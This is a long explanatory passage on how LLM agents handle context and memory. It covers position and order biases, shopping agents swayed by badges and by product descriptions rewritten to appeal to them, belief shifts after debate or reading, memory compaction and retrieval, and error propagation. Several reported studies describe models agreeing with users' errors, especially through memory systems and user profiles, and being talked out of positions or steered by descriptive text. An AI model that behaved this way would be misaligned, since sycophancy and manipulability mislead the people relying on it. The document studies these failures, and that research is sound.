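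The two accounts are compatible, since one describes behaviour and the other describes the calculation behind it. The evidence account is more useful for predicting what an agent will do, although it is only approximate. It is least accurate about the effects of where information sits in the context and what surrounds it.

### Length and position

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answered questions less accurately when the passage with the answer was in the middle of a long context than when it was at either end. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) puts the difference between the first and middle positions at 15 to 25 percentage points.

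*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed some of the released data to separate the effects of position and length. Accuracy changed when the key passage moved among 20 documents, but stayed almost the same when the passage was kept first and the number of documents rose from 10 to 30. The reanalysis covers one model and quite short contexts, so it doesn't show that length is harmless.

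The models in the 2023 study are long obsolete, but the effect has outlived them in some settings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models by placing a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long context. They varied the length (8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens) and the surrounding text, which consisted of solved maths problems, unanswered maths problems or unrelated prose. Each condition had 50 problems. The table compares older and newer models from four Chinese developers, with accuracy at the end of the context followed by accuracy in the middle:

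| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash (older) | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX (older) | 90% → 56% | 90% → 64% |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (older) | 98% → 98% | 94% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
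| Kimi k2.5 (older) | 98% → 92% | 94% → 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

Three of the four newer models did well with solved problems, but all four did much worse in the middle of unanswered ones. With unrelated prose, position made almost no difference to any of the five older models at 8,000 tokens, and most of them showed no large drop at greater lengths either. The exception was the small Qwen 2.5-7B, which lost about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

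So competition from similar text explains at least part of the effect. Among the older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A model given many unanswered problems may be solving the wrong one, which is a failure to identify the task rather than to recall a fact. Zhang and colleagues accept that their data can't fully separate these explanations. With 50 problems per condition, a figure near 50% could be off by 14 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

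At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, it fully restored accuracy in only two of the four older models whose accuracy had dropped. The second copy changes several things at once, including recency and repetition, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic check rather than a fix.

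Agents often choose from a short list of actions, but a longer context can still make their choices less accurate. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to select from set options. All three were less accurate at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000. Accuracy was lowest when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the context, where Jev scored 80.4%. The tests did not include the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

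The shape of the effect also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long contexts, found the usual dip in accuracy in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs. But when models had to restore a missing sentence, accuracy was highest in the middle, apparently because they relied on superficial cues such as overlapping words.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that a model's difficulty using information in the middle of a long history does not justify a harness cutting that part out, since the model may still be using it. In the kettle case, the note about the carrier could easily end up in the middle of a long exchange. The model might sometimes overlook the note there, but it could not use the note at all if the harness had deleted it.

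### Order and wording in agents that buy

Position also influences choices between options that are all visible. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site that showed eight products in two rows of four. A model received a screenshot and a request to buy something suitable for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because these changes were random, differences in what the agents bought can be attributed to them.

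They then fitted a model in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$, the sum of contributions from its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The probability of choosing it is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

These contributions work like evidence in log-odds. An "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$. The table gives the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. (The figures for the top row apply the same calculation to the published coefficients.)

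| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |

Unlike a better rating, and perhaps a badge, a position that researchers assign at random is no reason to buy a product. Yet for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

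Position effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so the layout of the page is at most part of the cause.

They also tested wording by having a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. The rewritten product's average share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

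Real buyers usually also have to find sellers and deal with them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid for an offer. A customer gained only if the purchase met every requirement, and gained more at a lower price. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain.

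Longer lists of search results made outcomes worse for customers. With 100 results instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal buyer could ignore the extra results and lose nothing. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, some of which then made the first offers.

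All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal, which gave speed of response an advantage 10 to 30 times that of quality. Waiting carried no penalty in this market, so the models lacked the reason a hurried human customer might have for accepting the first decent offer.

A later test suggests that the crudest order effects are limited to weak models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with partly randomised details, in 3,600 tasks. Each model did every task twice, with the options swapped the second time. Five models, all small and with publicly available weights, chose the first option 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, though order still swayed some of them. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the first option 80.7% of the time, while the Qwen3 models in this group chose it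 only about 20% of the time.

PriceBench also shows how much a model's choice depends on its weights, given the same context. Mean spending on identical two-hotel tasks ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini. At a rate of around $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point in a hotel's review score, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222 more, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500 more.

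The format of the prompt also changed these amounts. When Kireyev asked Phi-4 Mini to reason in writing before answering, the value it placed on a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. When he added a description of the client, Gemma2 9B's value rose from $70 to $215. The six models he retested stayed in roughly the same order when ranked by how much they would spend, so format changed the strength of a preference more than its direction.

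### Context against training, and instructions against data

Sometimes the context contradicts what the model learned in training. In the log-odds account, training sets the starting point, and the contradicting evidence has to be strong enough to overcome it. The model should immediately accept the shop's written rule that returns are allowed for only 14 days, because the shop sets the rule and training only taught the model what is typical. It should reject a retrieved note that February has 30 days. In each case, the model has to judge which source is more likely to be correct, using the same weights that produced its prior belief.

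Models can give context too much weight or too little. In the Torch tests described earlier, agents relied on documents for the wrong version of a library when their own knowledge would have served them better. The position effects show the opposite error, because a habit from training persists even when the model is told to drop it.

Allouah and colleagues told the shopping agents to ignore position, but this made little difference with either the screenshot or the plain list. Yet the latest models in the same study made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained.

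A likely reason is that the model can check each product against a budget, but to follow "ignore position" it has to remove an influence that may never appear in its written reasoning. A developer who wants to cancel out the effect of position would do better to shuffle the options and run the choice several times.

Attention also processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Markers in the context show which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and AI companies train models to give the developer's instructions priority, but this priority is a learned tendency that can vary with wording and position. A sentence in a product description can therefore influence the choice as an instruction would. The rewritten descriptions in the shopping study contained no commands, but some still changed what the agents bought.

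### Beliefs that shift during a session

A model's stated opinions can also change as a session goes on. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this change. They recorded a model's position on a question, gave it a task that added text to its context, and then asked the question again with all the new text still there.

In two kinds of task, models tried to change another model's mind. In a debate, two models with opposing views each tried to convince the other. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds using a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, selected because models disagreed about them.

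The other two kinds had no persuasive purpose. In one, the model read and summarised up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In the other, it researched the same material on the web. Both used 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty.

The researchers measured belief by making the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour either by asking the model what it would do or by giving it tools and a job. In one scenario, the model is on duty at a border checkpoint with tools to list applicants, inspect their documents, and approve or deny entry. A second model then classifies the actions as supporting one side or the other.

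The table shows the percentage of cases in which the position changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second:

| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
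| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Persuasion influenced GPT-5 even more than debate did. When the other model relied on facts and data, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%.

Research shifted stated beliefs less than reading did in all six models. Geng and colleagues attribute this to research agents collecting short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, partly because of copyright restrictions. The difference was much smaller for behaviour, and Grok 4's tool choices changed slightly more often after research than after reading. For GPT-5, the shift in stated beliefs after research was 1.7%, but its actions changed in 9.9% of cases, so anyone who checked only its stated beliefs would have concluded that research was nearly harmless.

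Over ten rounds of persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly early on, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

The study compares models' answers before and after a task, but gives no figure for how often a model changes its answer when nothing happens in between. A single model may also waver on questions on which different models disagree. This wavering may account for part of the smaller percentages, but it can't explain everything, because GPT-5 also moved an average of 29 points away from its initial stance on a 100-point scale after debate, and reading tended to shift stated beliefs towards the politics of the text.

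The behavioural measure is also questionable. In the border scenario, the model denied entry to an applicant whose documents were missing. The second model classified this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official with liberal views on immigration might have made the same decision. In the published example for moral dilemmas, the model has to say what it would decide as a city official. The 40.6% for GPT-5 after debate may therefore reflect decisions the model described rather than ones it carried out with tools.

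Geng and colleagues also tested which part of the reading caused the shifts. They hid the sentences most closely related to each question, and in a separate test they supplied only those sentences. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted in 90% of the selected cases both after reading the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information.

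Their own figures allow another reading, that the sentences may be redundant, like the two duplicate notes in the previous section, where either is enough and so removing one has no effect. The ten most relevant sentences alone shifted Grok 4 in 76.7% of cases, and the top 50 did so in 90%. But there were only 30 cases in each condition, and DeepSeek V3.1's much smaller shifts showed no clear pattern.

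### Reasonable updating or a fault

A model that never changed its position would be useless as an agent, because the point of looking up an order is to let the result affect the decision. A change should be judged by whether the text contained strong enough evidence to justify it.

How much a debate should change a model's view depends on how the arguments were chosen. A debater told to defend one side will produce arguments for it whether or not it is right, so the existence of those arguments is little evidence for that side. The same is true of a book by a committed partisan. An ideal reasoner would still learn from any new facts, but it would allow for what the other side might have said. A model that ends up agreeing with whichever side it read last isn't making that allowance. A developer can check for this by presenting both sides in each order.

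The 54.7% figure can't show how much of GPT-5's movement was of this kind. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers. On the safety questions, a model that switches from refusing to helping may have corrected its excessive caution, or its opponent may have talked it out of a sound refusal, and the percentage counts both as shifts.

The refund agent has an easier standard to meet, because the shop has written down what should count. Suppose the customer with the kettle sends ten messages after a refusal. If one includes a photograph of the carrier's card dated 5 March, the agent should become more likely to pay, since the card is evidence of when the parcel arrived. If all ten complain that a 30-day limit is unfair, they add nothing about the delivery date. The customer may be right about the limit, but only the shop can change it.

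The shop could test which kind of influence is at work by rerunning the last call with the ten complaints replaced by ten messages of similar length about something else. If the refund rate drops, the complaints were affecting the decision in a way the rule doesn't allow. Information about one case can also affect decisions about another. If one session handles several customers, the photograph should make the agent more likely to refund the kettle, but not a toaster that someone else received on 20 February.

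## How memory is kept, recalled and reused

The note that led to the kettle refund passed through four steps. The agent wrote it during an earlier case, and it stayed in memory unchanged. A search retrieved it when the order record arrived, and the harness added it to the context. In many systems a language model also writes and tidies the notes, so a bad judgement recorded in one case can be mistaken for a fact weeks later.

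### What goes into the store

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, divide an agent's long-term memory into three types with names from psychology. Episodic memory records particular tasks and how they went, semantic memory holds facts about the world, and procedural memory holds rules and methods. Many assistants also keep a profile of each user. The refund agent could hold all four:

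| Type of record | Example in the refund agent's store | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Event (episodic) | "Refunded order 4102 after the customer sent a photo of the carrier's card" | The decision was wrong, or right only for that case |
| Fact (semantic) | "Parcels marked as delivered on 2 March arrived on 5 March" | The fact has expired or was never true |
| Procedure | "Look for notes on carrier errors before counting the days" | The rule is too broad |
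| User profile | "Customer since 2019; says she works in consumer law" | The agent gives the customer's opinions too much weight |

Records of events are long and full of details that won't recur, so developers often have a model condense them into facts and rules. The model has to judge which details matter. For example, the agent might reduce the delay on 2 March to the rule "this carrier's dates run three days early", which is wrong even though it is shorter and easier to find than the original record.

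### Merging and deleting

Stored notes pile up, and some repeat or contradict others. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, describe a system that turns users' corrections into rules and handles conflicts between them. If one person corrects the agent twice on the same point, the later rule replaces the earlier one. If two people disagree, the system stores both rules and chooses between them at recall. It uses the rule of whoever is asking, then the rule with more corrections behind it, and if neither test decides, it supplies no rule. This suits colleagues who like their reports formatted differently, but it would be a bad way to set a refund limit, because a manager's rule should apply no matter how many clerks have corrected the agent the other way.

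To delete records sensibly, a system needs an estimate of what each one is worth. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a score adapted from an earlier method called AutoRefine:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{uses}} \times \log(1 + \text{uses})$$

Every second round, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules that have at least three uses. A rule that came up in three tasks, all successful, scores 1.39, while one that came up in 50 tasks, 30 of them successful, scores 2.36. The score therefore favours an established rule with a mediocre record over a new one with a perfect record. It also counts successes that the agent would have had without the rule.

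### Compaction and what it loses

Compaction replaces the history of a task with a summary. After that, the agent can recover details the summary left out only by going back to the original history, which the harness must have kept somewhere the agent can search.

Suppose the kettle case runs to 60 calls and the summary includes the line "kettle delivered 5 March, refund due". That line keeps the conclusion but drops the carrier's date and the note that overruled it. If the customer then mentions that the parcel came on 2 March, the agent no longer has the evidence to weigh the two dates. A second compaction works from the first summary, so it can't restore what that summary left out.

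Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured a closely related loss. They studied commercial memory systems, which compress a conversation into short statements for use in later sessions. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a scientific misconception or a dubious moral principle to an assistant. A model then answered a related question, either with the whole conversation in its context or with only the extracted memories. The researchers took the questions that the model answered correctly with no context, and counted how often it switched to the answer that matched the user's error. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

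| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The amount of compression doesn't seem to explain this. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the extracted memories with summaries of various lengths, the error rate didn't consistently rise or fall with length, and it averaged about half the rate with extracted memories.

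Which parts of a conversation the memory system keeps matters more. Mem0 mostly extracts what the user said. On moral questions, its error rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view and 42.1% when the assistant had argued against it, so the objections had almost no effect on later answers. Zep's error rate fell from 24.8% with support to 15.7% with objections, apparently because it keeps some of what the assistant said. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% when the user had conceded the point, because the concession came from the user and was therefore stored.

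### Training a model to manage its memory

The methods so far follow procedures that developers wrote. Developers can instead train a model to manage its own memory. The model writes, rewrites, deletes and searches memories through tool calls, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the calls that led to a good final result. In MemAgent, a 2025 system by Hongli Yu and colleagues, a model reads a long text in pieces, rewrites a fixed-length memory after each piece, and answers from that memory. Training rewards correct answers, which teaches the model what to write down.

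Habits learned this way are in the model's weights, so the shop can't read or edit them as it could a written procedure. The model also learns to keep the information its training tasks required. If no training question required knowing who had supplied a date, dropping the source didn't lower the model's score, and it may continue to drop the source when it handles refunds.

Training also requires a way to tell good memories from bad ones. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the question and the extracted memories, whether the model would abandon a correct answer. Most scored under 70%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. They concluded that these inputs gave a trained filter little useful information. A larger classifier given the original conversation might do better, because the conversation contains the objections that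 extraction left out.

### Choosing what to recall

A harness can't put the whole store into the context, so it ranks the records. A common score for a record $m$ adds three terms:

$$S(m) = w_1 \cdot \text{relevance} + w_2 \cdot \text{recency} + w_3 \cdot \text{importance}$$

Relevance is how closely the record matches the query. Usually a separate model turns both texts into vectors, and the harness compares their directions. Recency falls as the record ages. Importance is a rating, which a language model often assigns when it writes the record. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) used a score of this form in a simulated town whose inhabitants were language models.

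Suppose the refund agent has three notes when the kettle claim arrives on 3 April. Each note's recency starts at 1 and halves every week, and the harness recalls only the note with the highest score.

| Note | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Equal weights | Recency doubled | Importance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels marked as delivered on 2 March arrived on 5 March (written 20 March) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.5 | **1.65** | 1.90 | 2.15 |
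| Staff refused a kettle refund claimed on day 33 (written 27 March) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.50 | **2.00** | 1.80 |
| Thieves are buying toasters with stolen cards: send toaster refunds to staff (written 13 March) | 0.2 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.45 | **2.33** |

With equal weights, the harness recalls the note about the carrier, and the agent counts from 5 March and pays. If the shop doubles the weight on recency, the harness recalls the refused kettle claim. The agent then has only the carrier's date, so it counts 32 days and passes the case to staff. If the shop doubles the weight on importance instead, the harness recalls the toaster warning, which is irrelevant to kettles, and the agent again passes the case to staff. The refund rule, the model and the notes are the same each time.

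Recency is a poor guide in this case because those parcels' arrival date will never change. It would be a good guide for choosing between two notes on the shop's current return limit, so a single recency weight for all types of record can't suit both cases.

The shop could also recall several notes at once, though more isn't always better. Wang and colleagues varied how many past attempts their agent retrieved. On household tasks, it succeeded 86.0% of the time when it retrieved one past attempt, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. On a shopping test, the figures were 46.0%, 54.0% and 48.7%.

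Searching memory by relevance can also miss entries that apply to the task. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of a correction to include "USD" next to amounts of money. The correction applies to a question about any company's revenue, but the two texts have so little in common that a search by meaning won't find it. Their system labels such formatting rules when it saves them and supplies them without a search.

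For other records, the system combines a search by meaning with a search by keywords. A record ranked $r_1$ by one and $r_2$ by the other scores

$$\frac{1}{60 + r_1} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2}$$

The formula favors agreement between the two searches. A record that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317, while one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307.

How the harness presents the memories it finds also affects the answer. In one comparison by Bensal and colleagues, the same memories led to errors on 31.2% of moral questions with the usual memory prompt and on 20.0% with a prompt written for chat history.

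### Agents copy what they recall

A past case in the context serves as an example, and models tend to follow examples. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the output in that record.

They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now long out of date. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 to 180 records and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four ways of deciding what to add to the store:

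| What the agent adds | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though only barely for the CIC-IoT Agent. Strict selection was best throughout. It stands in for a human reviewer, but it also gives the agent a correct answer to check against, which most deployed agents lack. The third row is closer to what a company could afford, and its results are mixed. EHRAgent's accuracy nearly doubled, but AgentDriver did worse than with its original records.

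The evidence for experience-following comes from plots of running averages, in which input and output similarity rise together as the store grows. Two averages that both rise over time will correlate even if individual outputs follow their examples only loosely, so the plots may overstate the effect. However, the same pattern appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Copying leads to what Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays a claim on day 34 and stores the case. A week later, someone claims on day 35. The search finds the earlier case because the two are alike, the agent pays again, and its memory now holds two bad precedents.

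To measure this, the researchers ran a second version of AgentDriver that retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's own path with the correct one. The normal version started out worse. When it stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap kept widening. With strict selection, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the normal version was ahead.

A record can also be accurate and still mislead. Two kettle claims may use nearly the same words although one parcel came late and the other on time, which makes either a bad model for the other. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Their remedy is to judge a record by the tasks that used it. If the agent has retrieved a record $k$ times, where $k$ is above some minimum, and $u_j$ rates the result of the $j$-th of those tasks, the system deletes the record when

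$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \le \beta$$

When records were judged against the correct answers, this raised EHRAgent's accuracy from about 39% to 42.65% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. Also deleting rarely retrieved records shrank EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 248 without reducing its accuracy. When a language model judged the records instead, deletion lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. An unreliable judge does harm both by letting bad records in and by removing good ones.

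### Rules that return after deletion

Wang and colleagues describe "error reproduction", in which an error persists after the record that introduced it is deleted. For example, the refund agent might store the false rule "this carrier's dates run three days early" and so pay claims that are 31, 32 and 33 days old. The payments go through and the customers are pleased, so the cases look like successes. When the agent next distils its recent cases into rules, it finds a run of late claims that it paid and infers the same rule again. If the shop deletes the rule but leaves the cases, the agent may soon relearn it.

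Their proposal, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of what happened and throws away the lessons. The agent stores each attempt with its outcome. For a new task it retrieves up to five similar attempts and uses them in one of four ways:

- It reads the attempts as they are.
- It extracts patterns of action from the successes.
- It draws up a broader strategy from the successes.
- It writes warnings from the failures, with one success for contrast.

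After the task, it deletes any guidance it wrote. A selector chooses among the four ways by looking up ten similar earlier tasks and averaging how well each way worked, giving more weight to tasks that are more similar or more recent. It deducts a little for the extra model call and adds a bonus for ways it has seldom tried.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world), WebShop (finding a product that fits a description) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The agents practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks and then faced new ones. Reflexion, an older method, has the agent keep written reflections on its attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent:

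| Model and test | No memory | Reflexion | Stored attempts | Stored lessons | Both stored | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | **54.7** |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | **46.3** |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | **96.0** |
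| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | **52.6** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | **98.0** | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | **53.3** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | **59.9** |

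Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it lost to Reflexion on ALFWorld and to storing both attempts and lessons on ScienceWorld. Both losses and its narrowest win, with Llama on WebShop, were by about one task. It also made slightly fewer model calls on average than the other three memory designs, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for stored attempts.

Agents with stored attempts did better than agents with no memory in every row, which seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that storing everything does harm. Wang and colleagues store the outcome with each attempt, which may make a model less likely to copy failed ones, while Xiong and colleagues' records held only the task and what the agent did. The newer models and different tasks may also have helped.

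The cleanest test of Anti-Persistence compares discarding the guidance with keeping it for later tasks. Wang and colleagues found that keeping it lowered success in all four settings they tried. Success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama on ALFWorld, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen. Having GPT-5.5 vet the lessons raised success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored lessons, but adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

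These results show that stored lessons can hurt performance, but not that errors reproduce in the way Wang and colleagues suggest, since old guidance might fit new tasks badly. The evidence for reproduction itself is a correlation. The researchers flagged any lesson whose use coincided with a success rate at least five points lower. In most of six settings, lessons descended from flagged ones were more often flagged too. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern by lowering success rates for both parent and descendant. Anti-Persistence also doesn't fully prevent errors from being passed on, because temporary guidance still shapes the attempts that the agent stores.

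### Whether agents follow stored corrections

An agent can recall a correction and still not act on it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built a benchmark, DC-Bench, to test whether agents act on corrections. In each of its 71 scenarios, someone corrects an agent's work on one company, and the agent later does similar work on another. A correction might concern which measure of revenue to use for large clients. GPT-4 then grades the later work against a list of requirements. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

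| Memory | Compliance | Tokens added per query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| Mem0 (facts) | 12% | 25 |
| Zep (facts) | 15% | 4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory (procedures) | 34% | 1,207 |
| Memp (procedures) | 49% | 1,545 |
| Plain search of past sessions | 55% | 1,705 |
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor's full system | 95% | 159 |

The winning system rewrites each correction as a command and links it to the point in the work where it would have prevented the mistake. When the agent reaches a similar point, the harness adds the command to the system instructions. The system also draws rules from the agent's own failed tool calls, so it can learn from mistakes that nobody pointed out.

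Vahdat and Vaezipoor built the benchmark, the winning system and the marking lists, and also adapted the two procedural systems, so the 95% result needs independent confirmation. The low scores for Mem0 and Zep are also weak evidence about whether models follow the corrections they remember. Those systems added an average of only 25 and 4 tokens per query, respectively, so in most cases the correction is very unlikely to have reached the context. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that other settings might have improved both systems' scores.

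A fairer test of compliance kept the original conversation in the context. The agent then complied 69% of the time, and adding the compiled rules raised this to 90%. Much of the difference came from the rules about failed tool calls, which the conversation never stated. When the researchers attached a one-sentence reason to each command, compliance stayed the same or dropped slightly. They attributed this to the model evaluating the reason and sometimes overriding the rule.

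DC-Bench and Wang and colleagues' test measure different things, although the first appears to favour stored rules and the second appears to count against them. Most of the rules in DC-Bench come from a person who knows what they want, and the agent succeeds by doing as that person asked. Each scenario also starts with an empty store, so a bad rule cannot shape later records. Wang and colleagues' agents wrote their own lessons over ten rounds and were judged on whether they succeeded at the task. Both sets of results are consistent with having the refund agent keep a manager's corrections as rules and work out everything else afresh from its past cases.

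### User profiles and agreeable advice

A remembered profile can improve an agent's advice, for instance by recording that someone is allergic to nuts. It can also make the agent too ready to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta with 14 models and 3,298 messages. Each message made a claim that called for correction or caution, and was worded to get agreement from a model talking to a particular invented user. The researchers varied what came before the message and counted how often the model agreed when it shouldn't have.

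| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

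All 14 models became more agreeable when given the user's own profile, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect doesn't come simply from the presence of profile-like text. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens separated the profile from the message.

The users and messages are synthetic, so the figures don't show how often real assistants give in. Some messages also made claims about the user's own life that nobody could check. A profile may make such a claim more credible, so a little of the extra agreement could be reasonable.

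Memory systems had much larger effects on answers to Bensal and colleagues' moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's error in 1.6% of cases when it had the whole conversation in its context and in 40.2% when it had Mem0's memories of the conversation. Kimi K2.5 did so in 69.8% of cases with Mem0. When the user had been right, memories of the user's views led models to change 72% to 87% of their wrong moral answers. The models seem to have leaned towards whatever view the memory system attributed to the user.

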